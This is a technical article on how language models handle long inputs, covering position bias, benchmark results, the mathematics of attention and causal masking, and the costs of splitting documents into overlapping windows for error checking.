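In a more realistic test, Chroma asked models questions about a chat history of roughly 113,000 tokens and compared their answers with those they gave when they received only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the short version, and thinking mode raised scores on both without closing the gap. Claude models often declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the chat history did not give the dates it needed, although both were there. A user who asks such a model to check a document may be told that it found no errors and wrongly conclude that there are none.

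Position did matter in a test where the output was as long as the input. Chroma asked models to copy a text exactly. The text was one word repeated up to 10,000 times with a single different word among them, such as "apples" in a row of "apple". The Claude and GPT models were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning. This is a primacy effect without the recovery at the end that would make the curve U-shaped. As in proofreading, the model has to process every word, but it also has to reproduce the text, which a checker who only lists errors doesn't have to do.

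*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) had already separated tasks by how much of the input they need, testing 59 models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. For question answering, it placed the answer passage at six evenly spaced points among passages that a search program had retrieved, to even out any position bias in the score. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o dropped only from 73.9 at 8,000 tokens to 70.2 at 128,000. When the task was to rank passages by relevance, its score fell from 86.9 to 50.0. Ranking gets harder as the input grows because there are more passages to compare. Almost all models did perfectly on the simple needle test, so its scores were of little use for predicting performance on either task.

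### Novels

A novel resembles a long report more than a set of unrelated passages does, because its later chapters depend on earlier ones. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke et al., 2025) tested seven models released in early 2025 on 40 novels. The models had to summarise the plot in one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character and estimate how much time passes in the story. The researchers conclude that none of the models keeps a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens.

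The scores are milder than that conclusion. They run from 0 to 1, and the table shows three models' results by length of novel:

| Task and model | Under 32K tokens | 32K–64K | 64K–128K | Over 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Summary, Llama 4 Scout | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Summary, DeepSeek V3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Locations, GPT-4.1 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
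| Locations, Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Locations, DeepSeek V3 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1's summaries did not get worse with length. Scores for tracking characters did fall, but they were already very low for short novels. Each cell averages only ten novels.

The scoring method is also a problem, because the researchers had no correct answers written by people. They compared each model's answer for the whole novel with its own answers for single chapters, joined together. An average chapter had about 3,700 tokens, close to the 4,000-token windows in the earlier example, so the scores measure how far a whole-document reading agrees with a windowed one. If a model misjudged something in a single chapter but got it right when given the whole book, its score would fall.

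### What the makers of newer models report

Developers now report very high scores for their own models on some long-context tasks. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. In tests of this kind, a long conversation contains several similar requests, and the model must return the reply to one of them, such as the third. A score of 100% means the model made no errors at any tested position. At 96.3%, even if every lost point came from the middle third, the score there would still be about 89%, assuming the targets were spread evenly.

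Anthropic has published results on GraphWalks, a test in which the input is a long list of links between nodes with random names. In one version, the model has to start at a given node and follow the links outwards. The website Agentpedia reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had an F1 of 91.1 on this version at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had 85.9 and 68.1. Longer inputs contain larger graphs, so part of the decline comes from a harder problem. In the other version, the model has to find every node that links directly to a given one, and Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. It can evidently collect scattered lines from an input of that length when it is given the exact name to look for.

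These models are a step behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, and overall scores don't show how accuracy varies with position. Developers rarely publish accuracy by position. In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues checked the official documents for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 for seven families of long-context tests. None of the four models' main results included any of these tests, though tests of coding and agent work were common.

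### Tasks that need every part of the input

*Oolong* (2025) is a benchmark whose answers depend on information from all over the input. Half of it uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. According to *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), the questions about these transcripts involve counting, combining and looking up events in conversations that can run to millions of tokens.

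The leading models of November 2025 did poorly. The other half of *Oolong* is synthetic and packs far more relevant information into the same number of tokens, yet many models scored about the same on both halves at equal length. That suggests length itself was a large part of the difficulty. Some strong models also checked so much of a dense input so carefully that they reached their limit on reasoning tokens, when a quicker, less exact method might have worked better. A model looking for errors in a 100-page report faces the same choice between checking each sentence closely and reaching the last page.

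These results are a year old, and multi-needle scores have since risen a great deal, but that doesn't guarantee progress on counting. A multi-needle question specifies what to look for and has one correct reply, while a count is wrong if the model misses a single event.

### What removes the effect and what brings it back

Position makes little difference to current large models when the question comes last, the input is short and the relevant passage looks different from its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues also found that it made little difference in 64,000 tokens of ordinary prose for three of the five models they tested on it. Thinking mode helps in the 20-passage test, but it doesn't remove the effect of position when a model has to pick one problem from hundreds of similar ones.

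Small models are still prone to position effects, even in easy conditions. In larger models, the strongest trigger is text that competes with the target, especially if the model also has to work out which part of the input to act on. When the output is long, models can again do better on content at the beginning of the input. The gaps between positions are wider in languages other than English, usually by a few points.

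People who ask a model to proofread a report normally state the task clearly at the start or end, so confusion over which problem to solve should not arise. The other trigger, a target that resembles the text around it, is harder to avoid. In a 100-page report on one clinical trial, a wrong patient count sits among many correct counts in nearly identical sentences, so it stands out far less than a maths problem in a news article.

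## Why does a model use some positions better than others?

Several parts of a language model's design favour one end of the input. Causal masking, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, favours the beginning, while the usual ways of encoding word order favour the end. Training also matters, and researchers have made small models recall the beginning of a list better, or the end, or both, by changing the training task. These factors don't determine the size of the bias, and large models with the same basic design show gaps of only a few points between positions on the 20-passage test.

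### How a passage loses its share of attention

The weights in attention's weighted sum come from matching tokens with each other. Each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The score sᵢⱼ is higher when the query of token i matches the key of token j better, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ), over all k ≤ i

The model uses these weights to add up the values.

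Suppose a question matches the relevant passage with a score of 5 and, for simplicity, each passage is a single token. The table shows the relevant passage's weight when the other passages are unrelated (score 0) and when they are distractors (score 4).

| Other passages | All unrelated | All distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 94% | 23% |
| 19 | 89% | 13% |
| 99 | 60% | 2.7% |
| 999 | 13% | 0.3% |

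The relevant passage's score stays the same, but its share falls because the sum in the denominator grows. In this example, 19 distractors reduce that share as much as 999 unrelated passages do.

The last row looks worse than it is because softmax is exponential. If training raises the relevant passage's score by 2.3, that makes up for ten times as much text. Each layer also runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, so one head can pick out the relevant passage while the others do different work. That helps less with error checking, because an instruction to find mistakes doesn't resemble any particular passage.

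The formula does not depend on the order of the passages. It can explain why longer inputs and distractors lower accuracy, but explaining position bias requires a mechanism that treats positions differently.

### Causal masking favours the beginning

Imagine a text of four tokens in which every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the fourth token is an equal mix of all four. In the second layer, it averages over four tokens that all contain some of the first token, while only one of them contains any of the fourth. The advantage grows with every layer:

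| Layers | Share of token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text contains. The proof relies on the fact that softmax can make a weight tiny but never zero, so the first token always has a route to every later one. Layers that attend only a fixed distance back slow this but don't stop it.

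The researchers also tested the idea on small networks that had to report the label of one item in a list of eight. In training, the right item was equally likely to be in any position. In testing, they put the same item in two positions, counted only one of the labels as correct and measured which position the network favoured. Networks with more layers favoured the beginning more, whichever position encoding they used.

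The proof covers a simplified model with only attention layers. Real models with dozens of layers do not use only the first token, so something must counteract the bias toward it.

### Position encodings favour the end

Apart from the mask, attention does not depend on word order, so models need a position encoding to represent where each token is. The MPT models from the 2023 experiments use a scheme called ALiBi, which subtracts m × d from the score of a token d places back. This multiplies the token's weight, relative to the current token's, by exp(−md). If m is 0.01, a token 100 places back keeps 37% of its relative weight and a token 1,000 places back keeps about 0.005%.

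Llama and Qwen models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on the distance d between them. Under simplifying assumptions, Wu and colleagues show that this also makes the attention weight fall with distance, roughly as exp(−cd²/10⁸), where c is a constant. If c is 1, a token 1,000 places back keeps 99% of its relative weight and a token 10,000 places back keeps 37%. The effect is therefore weak over a few thousand tokens, the length of the 20-passage test.

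Depth shifts influence toward earlier tokens, while decay favors recent ones. With ALiBi, the most influential token after t layers is roughly t/(eᵐ − 1) places back, where m is the decay rate. For m = 0.1, that is about 300 tokens back after 32 layers and 600 after 64. In a long text, influence therefore peaks somewhere before the end instead of dipping in the middle, so masking and decay are not enough to produce a U-shaped curve. In Wu and colleagues' networks, a U appeared only when the training data had always put the answer in the first or last position, and not when the answers were spread evenly.

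### Attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted models to process endless text without running out of memory, so they stored keys and values for only the latest 1,024 tokens. Predictions got much worse as soon as the first tokens dropped out. On a book of 65,000 tokens, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

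The first four tokens of a book matter to the model mainly because of their position, not their wording. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60. They named these tokens attention sinks. Softmax weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text matches the query, so the spare weight has to go somewhere. The first tokens are a convenient place for it because every later token can attend to them.

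In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted an attention head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads had one on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. In small models they trained themselves, sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. When they replaced softmax with a function whose attention weights don't have to add up to 1, models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks.

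Attention sinks can't by themselves explain primacy. The ratio between the attention weights of two tokens depends only on their own scores, so a sink takes the same proportion of weight from page 1 as from page 50, which doesn't make a passage on page 1 easier to use. Gu and colleagues also found that the first token has an unusually small value vector, so the large weight on it adds little to the result.

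Researchers still disagree about what attention sinks do. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two interpretations. One is that a sink is a null position that a head attends to when no other position is relevant. The other is that the model stores information there and retrieves it later, which would make sinks more relevant to recall. The answer may differ between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to several components and notes that other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of these components.

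### What the training task demands

In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (October 2025), Salvatore, Wang and Zhang asked whether position bias is a sensible adaptation to what a model has to do. They trained three models from scratch, two sizes of GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, on tasks from the psychology of human memory, using lists of 64 random nouns.

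| Task | What the model had to output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | The whole list, in any order | Near-perfect recall, starting from the first words |
| Running span | The last 1 to 7 words | Better recall towards the end |
| Both together | The last few words, then the whole list | A U-shaped curve in both GPT-2 models |

Recency is easy to explain here because the running-span task asks about the last word more often than about the seventh from last. Primacy is more surprising because free recall tests every word equally. To find its source, the researchers trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which processes a list from left to right, also showed strong primacy. T5, an encoder-decoder model with two-way attention, recalled all positions about equally well. This supports the masking account, although the two networks differ in more than processing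 direction.

The researchers then disabled the attention layers with strong sinks. Free recall got worse across the whole list, especially at the first word, and the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks no longer showed a U-shaped curve. Performance on running span hardly changed. Sinks therefore seem to matter for primacy, despite the gap in the argument above. However, this test can't isolate the effect of the sinks, because disabling a whole attention layer also removes everything else the layer does.

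The Llama model is the closest of the three to a modern one, and it recalled the combined lists almost perfectly at every position. Its bias showed only in the order of its answers, which began with words from either end of the list. In a repeat of the experiment with a fill-in-the-blanks task, which is closer to ordinary training, the GPT-2 models again showed a clear U-shaped bias and Llama a much smaller one.

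The two sets of experiments point to different sources for the advantage of the beginning. Wu and colleagues got a U-shaped curve only by putting training answers at both ends, while Salvatore and colleagues got one without favouring the beginning. Both used short lists and few kinds of task, so neither shows what mix of demands a model meets when it trains on trillions of words of ordinary text.

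### Is the valley there before training?

Two theories from 2026 include the residual connection, which Wu and colleagues' proof left out. With this connection, each layer adds its result to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it, so the last token's own content can pass straight through to the output.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, applied this to models that have had no training. With random parameters, all scores are close to zero, and each token averages evenly over the earlier ones, as in the four-token example. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the text, H the number of layers and α the share of each layer's output that comes from attention rather than from the residual connection. The influence of position x on the final output is then

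ρ(x) = Σ C(H, r) (1 − α)^(H−r) αʳ (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r − 1)!, summed over r from 1 to H

Here C(H, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the H layers. The last token gets an additional share of (1 − α)^H. For 24 layers and α = 0.1, a token halfway through the text has 0.46 times the average influence, and one just before the end has 0.21 times the average. The last token gets 8% of the total.

The formula gives high influence at both ends of the text, but it doesn't match the lost-in-the-middle effect well. Influence declines throughout the text and then jumps at the last token, so by this measure the worst place for a passage in an untrained model is just before the last token, not in the middle. Chowdhury's measurements after training show strong influence over the final 10% to 15% of the text, so the advantage of the last passages, as opposed to the last token, appears to come from training.

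Chowdhury checked the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model with half a billion parameters, using 2,048 tokens of input. The untrained model matched the predicted curve closely, and removing RoPE made almost no difference. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one before training and about 1,000 times after. Chowdhury concludes that the lost-in-the-middle effect is a "structural inevitability" of deep models of this type, but adds that it may be possible to overcome the bias and that influence isn't a direct measure of retrieval accuracy.

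Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* how causal masking pulls influence towards the beginning of a text, while residual connections and position encodings pull it towards the end. Instead of assuming a fixed attention share α, they measured the share in each layer of ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, then compared the predicted influence of each position with the measured influence. The attention-only model misplaced influence by an average of 62% of the text's length, and theirs by 9%. They also proved that influence need not collapse onto the first token as layers are added, provided that the attention shares of all the layers add up to a finite total.

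One of Herasimchyk and colleagues' models, Qwen3-8B, allows a direct test of whether failure in the middle is "inevitable". The influence of its input tokens was clearly U-shaped, yet in Li and colleagues' 20-passage test its accuracy in English varied by only a few points across positions. The comparison is imperfect because Herasimchyk and colleagues used the version without instruction tuning and texts of 256 tokens. Still, weaker influence in the middle evidently doesn't have to lower accuracy there. It could matter more in harder tests, such as finding one maths problem among hundreds, but then whether the model fails in the middle depends on the difficulty of the task.

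The shape of the bias also changes with input length. The untrained-model formula can't explain this because it depends only on relative position. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy was U-shaped, higher near the beginning and end than in the middle, for inputs of up to about half a model's context window. In longer inputs, the advantage of the beginning faded and accuracy was highest near the end. A 40,000-token report takes up only 4% of a million-token window, far less than half.

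The mathematics does not show that the effect is inevitable either. Huan and Yuan (2026) state in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* that their analysis does not prove that masking and residual connections always produce it. In their framework, recency also requires a task or output stage that favours the end of the input. The design of these models makes some positions easier to learn to use, but training can make up much of the difference.

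### Correcting the attention directly

If uneven attention causes a model to miss passages, evening it out should help. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Found in the Middle* with small models that are now old. They first gave Vicuna-7B the 20-passage test and collected the questions it got wrong when the answer was in the 10th passage. For each passage, they averaged the attention weights of its tokens over all layers and heads as the model began its answer.

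Average attention formed a U, higher on the first and last passages than on the middle ones. The U remained after the researchers shuffled the passages, so it didn't come from the content. The model also responded to relevance, because the 10th passage got more attention when it contained the answer than when it didn't. To see which passage the model had relied on, the researchers compared the wording of its answer with each passage. In 74% of 712 wrong answers, the closest match was in the half of the passages that received more attention.

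They then assumed that attention to a passage is a simple sum:

attention = relevance + position bias + noise

Researchers estimated the bias at each position by placing the same meaningless dummy passage there and recording the attention it received. They subtracted this from the attention to a real passage in the same position to estimate the real passage's relevance. When the answer was in the middle of 20 passages, the raw attention weights ranked the right passage in the top three for 21% of the questions, compared with 15% for random guessing. Subtracting the bias raised this to 68%. Asking the model to judge the relevance of each passage separately gave 40%. The model's attention did distinguish the right passage from the others, but position bias hid the difference.

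Finally, they changed the attention weights while the model was answering, to weight each passage by its estimated relevance. They tested this on Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-7B with two question sets and lists of 10 and 20 passages. Accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points when the answer was in the middle, and it rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, question set, list length and position. Changing the weights also added to the gains from moving relevant passages to the edges of the list.

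This is better evidence of cause than the U-shaped averages, because the researchers changed the attention and the answers improved. But the new weights both removed the position bias and concentrated attention on the passages that seemed most relevant. Concentrating attention this way is like lowering the distractors' scores in the softmax example, which would help at any position. The gains at the beginning and end of the list suggest that this was part of the benefit.

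The method needs an extra run of the model for each position and access to the model's internal weights, which users of commercial models don't have. It also depends on a question that makes some passages more relevant than others. Hsieh and colleagues say that the bias may be useful in some tasks and that they did not find its root cause.

### Models without a causal mask

Diffusion language models start with an answer made of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Their tokens attend in both directions, so these models should not show primacy if causal masking is what causes it.

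Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025), in *Masks Can Be Distracting*, tested two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, against similar conventional models. Each input contained ten examples of a rule, such as picking the adjective from three words, among 40 examples of a different rule, and ended with the test question. The diffusion models did best when the ten useful examples stood just before the question, and their accuracy fell steadily as the examples moved further away. Accuracy did not recover at the beginning of the input, so it did not form a U-shaped curve.

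When Piskorz and colleagues moved the question to another place in the input, the best position for the examples moved with it. The models relied more on text close to the blank they were filling. The researchers suspect that the training method causes this, because it gives extra weight to cases with few blanks, where the neighbouring words are usually enough to guess the missing one.

Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Prefilling-dLLM*, found the same preference only in longer inputs. Dream-7B answered every question correctly at all ten positions in inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, twice its training length. In inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, it did better when the relevant text was nearer the answer. With only 30 questions per position, the test could detect a large decline but not a gap of a few points.

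Together with the flat recall of T5, these results support the view that processing text from left to right causes primacy. They also show that removing the mask does not make a model use every position equally well. A diffusion model checking a long report would presumably have the most trouble using text far from the part of the answer it was filling in.

### What attention measurements prove

An attention weight shows how much of a token's value goes into one calculation, but not whether that value changed the answer. Gu and colleagues found that the first token can receive most of the weight in a head and contribute almost nothing. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) therefore estimated how much each position contributed to the prediction through each layer. In four models, the contribution of recent words grew with every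 layer, while the contribution of the first words was largest in the early layers. Scrambling the words hardly changed the pattern.

This need not contradict the claim that depth favours the beginning. The masking theories describe how much each part of the original input influences the output, whereas Rahimi and colleagues measured where the useful information was at each layer. By the last layer, attention has already moved information from early words into the representation of the last token, which the model uses to predict the next one. Page 1 can therefore seem unimportant at a late layer even though the prediction depends on it.

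Measures of influence have a similar limit. Piskorz and colleagues also calculated how much a small change to each input token would alter the model's answer. This influence was U-shaped across positions for all their models, including the diffusion models, whose accuracy was not U-shaped. The tests weren't identical, since the influence test scattered the useful examples among the others, but they show that influence can be U-shaped when accuracy isn't.

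If an attention map for the 40,000-token report shows little weight on page 50, that is a reason to suspect that the model uses that page poorly, but it doesn't show that the model missed an error there. Only a test that moves the same error from page to page can show that.

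## What does a model lose when it sees only one window at a time?

A model that sees only one window at a time can't find a mistake in a report's total if the total is in one window and the numbers that make it up are in another. How often this happens depends on how far apart the passages are and how the program cuts the text.

### The chance that two passages share a window

Suppose the earlier passage is at token p and the later one at token p + d. (For passages longer than one token, d runs from the first token of the earlier one to the last token of the later one.) A window that starts at token s covers tokens s to s + W − 1, so it contains both passages if s lies between p + d − W + 1 and p. That range holds W − d possible starting points. The program starts a window at every S-th token, so if W − d is at least S, one of the starts must fall in the range. If W − d is smaller, the chance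 is (W − d)/S for a pair that is equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the cuts:

P(d) = min(1, (W − d)/S) for d below W, and 0 for d of W or more

Since W − S is the overlap O, two passages are certain to meet only if they are no further apart than the overlap.

In the 40,000-token report, with W = 4,000 and O = 500, the stride is 3,500. Passages up to 500 tokens apart, a little over a page, always share a window. At 2,000 tokens the chance is 57%, and at 4,000 tokens, or ten pages, it is zero. A larger overlap helps only below that limit:

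| Overlap | Windows | Tokens read | 500 apart | 1,000 apart | 2,000 apart | 3,000 apart | 4,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40,000 | 88% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 500 | 12 | 45,500 | 100% | 86% | 57% | 29% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 52,000 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 19 | 76,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 3,000 | 37 | 148,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

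Raising the overlap from 500 to 3,000 tokens more than triples the amount of text the model reads, but the model still can't see both sides of a contradiction between page 5 and page 80 at once. If two related passages were placed at random in the report, they would share a window about 11% of the time with an overlap of 500 tokens and about 14% with an overlap of 2,000. Related passages in real reports tend to be close together, so they share a window more often, but we can't determine the share of errors the windows hide without knowing how the distances are distributed.

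Longer windows bring passages together with fewer calls and tokens. With W = 8,000 and an overlap of 500, the program needs six windows and 42,500 tokens, and passages 4,000 tokens apart now appear in the same window 53% of the time. But each call contains twice as much text in which the model can overlook something. To guarantee that any two passages appear together while keeping the pieces at 4,000 tokens, the program could send every pair of the ten non-overlapping pieces in a separate call. That takes 45 calls and 360,000 tokens, nine times the length of the report.

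Published systems use quite different settings. Pham (2026), in *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis*, cuts film scripts into pieces of about 30,000 characters with an overlap of 2,000, so a passage at the edge of one piece appears whole in the next. By the formula, two lines of a script that are 15,000 characters apart share a piece 54% of the time. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Push the Limit of Multi-modal Emotion Recognition by Prompting LLMs*, label the emotion of each line in a dialogue and use a stride of 1/t of the window, so every line appears in exactly t windows. With t = 3, any two lines up to two-thirds of a window apart always share at least one window, and the model reads the dialogue three times.

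### Five kinds of lost context

The cut can separate a sentence from several sorts of information that a checker would need. The examples in this table are invented:

| What is missing | Example | Result in a windowed check |
|---|---|---|
| A definition | Page 4 defines a "responder" as a patient whose blood pressure fell by at least 10 points. Page 60 counts a patient with an 8-point fall as a responder. | The call on page 60 has no rule to check the patient against. |
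| What a pronoun or abbreviation refers to | Page 2 introduces MI as short for "motivational interviewing". Page 70 recommends MI for smokers. | The model takes MI to mean a heart attack and reports a correct sentence as an error. |
| The numbers behind a total | A table on page 20 lists 104, 98 and 110 patients at three hospitals. Page 75 gives the total as 321. | The total looks as plausible as 312 would. |
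| A conflicting statement | Clause 4 of a contract requires 30 days' notice. Clause 27 requires 90. | Each clause is in order by itself. |
| Something that should appear and doesn't | Page 5 promises kidney tests at week 12. No later page gives the results. | No window contains the mistake. |

Most of these cases lower recall, but the abbreviation case lowers precision. If the model is instructed to flag undefined abbreviations, it may flag MI in each of the eleven later windows, even though the report defines it. Pronouns cause less trouble because the noun they refer to is usually a sentence or two away, well inside a 500-token overlap.

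When a total depends on many numbers, the formula applies to the distance between the first and last of them, counting the total as one of the numbers. A cut can therefore split a long table even when the total is directly below it.

The missing kidney results are the hardest case. The call on window 1 includes the promise of these results but can't establish that they are absent from the other eleven windows, and the calls on those windows don't include the promise. A pipeline can detect the omission only by carrying the promise forward and checking every later window for the results. A call on the whole document makes detection possible but not easy, because attention can only put weight on tokens that are present, and a missing passage has none.

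### What the merge step never receives

The merge step can join facts from different windows only if they appear in the model's output for each window, and the model writes each output without seeing the rest of the input.

Suppose the report records in window 2 that a batch of tablets was kept in a storeroom at 30 °C, and in window 8 that the tablets lose their strength above 25 °C. Neither sentence is a mistake on its own, so a model asked to list errors correctly returns an empty list for each window. In the trivia test with Claude Haiku 4.5, the merge step sometimes picked the wrong answer from a set that contained the right one. Here even a perfect merge step would fail, because it receives only the two empty lists and not the facts about the tablets.

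Asking for a summary of each window instead of a list of errors helps only a little. Let q be the chance that a given fact makes it into its window's summary. If the two facts survive independently, both reach the merge step with probability q². Assuming that the model notices the problem whenever both facts are in one input, the chance of finding it is

P(d) + (1 − P(d)) × q²

For facts more than 4,000 tokens apart, P(d) is zero, so the formula reduces to q². Summaries a tenth as long as the text might keep one fact in ten, which gives a 1% chance of keeping both. Keeping half of the facts raises this to 25%, but the merge call then has to process more than 20,000 tokens. Keeping all of them amounts to a whole-document call plus the work of summarizing. These figures are probably too high for the facts that matter here, since a storeroom temperature is the kind of detail that summaries leave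 out.

It helps to decide in advance which facts to keep. Pham has the model read the whole document once and propose a list of categories and fields, such as each character's role and relationships. The model then fills in these fields from each piece of text. If a later piece gives a different value, the program keeps both values and their locations in the source. This rule would preserve the conflict between 312 and 321 patients if the list has a field for the number of patients. Many pipelines that keep only the first value would discard the evidence of the conflict.

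The storeroom temperature would still be lost unless the model had created a field for it. Pham makes the same criticism of older systems that extract facts into tables with fixed columns, which leave out anything no one anticipated. Letting the model propose fields for each document reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The current version also limits how much each field can hold, so a document with many relevant details may lose some of them even when the right field exists.

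Merging results is easier when the model answers the same small question for every window. Zhang and colleagues' emotion system has the model output a probability for each emotion instead of a single label, because a vote among three labels can end in a tie. It then combines the predictions with weights that depend partly on how much of the dialogue each window covered. Combining predictions reduces random variation between calls, but it can't supply a line of dialogue that none of the windows contained, so the system also includes a summary of the whole dialogue in each prompt.

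### Every window still has a middle

Splitting the text into windows also changes each passage's position in the input. When the model reads the whole document in one call, a sentence on page 50 of the report has some 20,000 tokens on either side of it. In a 4,000-token window, the sentence is at most 2,000 tokens from an edge, and a tenth as much text competes with it for attention. Both changes should help a model that performs poorly on content in the middle of long inputs.

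Each window still has a middle, though, and it holds the same share of the text as the middle of the single long input. GPT-3.5-Turbo's weakness in the middle appeared with 20 passages, which would fit inside one of these windows. The remaining effect may be small for a large current model, but it isn't reliably smaller in shorter inputs. Among unanswered maths problems, MiMo-v2-Flash lost more in the middle of an 8,000-token input than in the middle of a 32,000-token one.

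Overlapping windows let a model read some passages twice. With an overlap of 500 tokens, it rereads only the text at the end of one window and the start of the next, which are the positions it probably handled best already. It reads the middle of each window once. An overlap of half the window works better because every passage, except at the two ends of the report, then falls once in the middle half of a window and once in the outer half. For example, a passage 1,500 tokens into one window is 3,500 tokens into the previous one. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme with t = 3, each line of dialogue appears once in each third of a window. Repeat readings are still worth less than independent checks, because the same model may well overlook the same error for the same reason.

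### Sliding windows inside the model

In a layer with sliding-window attention, the weighted sum for token i covers only the last w tokens instead of all the tokens up to i:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, over i − w + 1 ≤ j ≤ i

*Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) traces sliding-window attention to a 2020 paper by Beltagy and colleagues, which introduced the Longformer model. Developers use it to reduce computation. In a text of 40,000 tokens, each token attends to 20,000 others on average in an ordinary layer, but to at most 128 in a layer with w = 128. Developers commonly call the windowed layers local, and ordinary ones global or full-attention layers.

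Local layers don't isolate a piece of text in the way that a separate call does. Take w = 4. In the first layer, token 10 draws on tokens 7 to 10. In the second layer it draws on token 7 again, but by now the representation of token 7 contains something of tokens 4 to 7. Two layers therefore reach back 6 tokens, and three layers reach back 9. In general, if R is the reach after some number of layers, one more layer adds w − 1:

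R after L layers = L × (w − 1)

With 50 local layers and w = 1,024, information could in principle travel 51,150 tokens, more than the length of the whole report, but it only gets that far at the top layer. *CItruS* (2024) points out that after l layers the reach is about l windows. If a model handles some kind of information in its early layers, those layers may be unable to reach it when it is more than a few windows back.

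Local layers also lose the attention sinks once the window moves past the first few tokens. Predictions then collapse, which is why Xiao and colleagues' StreamingLLM keeps those tokens permanently. Newer models build a substitute into the attention formula. According to Ericsson (2025), in *what i've been reading*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds to each attention head's softmax a learned number that takes up spare attention weight without belonging to any token. These fixes keep predictions stable but don't recover text that has left the window.

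### Why the usable reach is shorter

Guangxuan Xiao, the lead author of the StreamingLLM paper, argued in a 2025 essay that L stacked layers with a window of w tokens reach far fewer than L × (w − 1) tokens. According to the summary of MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, the real reach is proportional to w alone, regardless of the number of layers. *LT2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops the same argument in more detail.

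Deng and colleagues assume that each token spreads its attention evenly over its window. A layer then moves information forward by a random distance between 0 and w − 1 tokens. Without residual connections, L layers add up L of these distances, and the sum follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is 0.29 × w × √L. They take twice this, 0.58 × w × √L, as the effective reach. But this measures the curve's width, and its centre is about L × (w − 1)/2 tokens back. Without residual connections, the top layer would therefore draw mostly on distant text and hardly at all on the latest words. Causal masking produces the same drift towards earlier tokens, and real models counteract it.

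Residual connections are one thing that counteracts it. Let α again be the attention share of a layer's output, which Deng and colleagues put at 1% to 10% in trained models. To cover a distance d, information needs at least d/w hops, and each hop multiplies what is left by α. If influence below a threshold ε doesn't count, the reach is

D ≈ w × ln(1/ε) / ln(1/α)

For ε = 1%, this is about 1.5 windows when α = 5% and 2 windows when α = 10%. The formula doesn't include the number of layers, L, so it implies that adding layers doesn't help.

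That conclusion is too strong, because the bound leaves out the number of layers in which a hop can take place. With 50 local layers and α = 5%, information makes 2.5 hops on average. In a full calculation of the same simplified model, about 35% of the influence on the last token comes from more than 1.5 windows back, not 1%. Depth does extend the reach, but slowly. The average distance is about L × α × w/2, or 1.25 windows here, and about 99% of the influence comes from within four windows, although the theoretical limit is 50. Xiao's practical point that the realistic range is a few windows rather than dozens therefore still holds for models of this depth.

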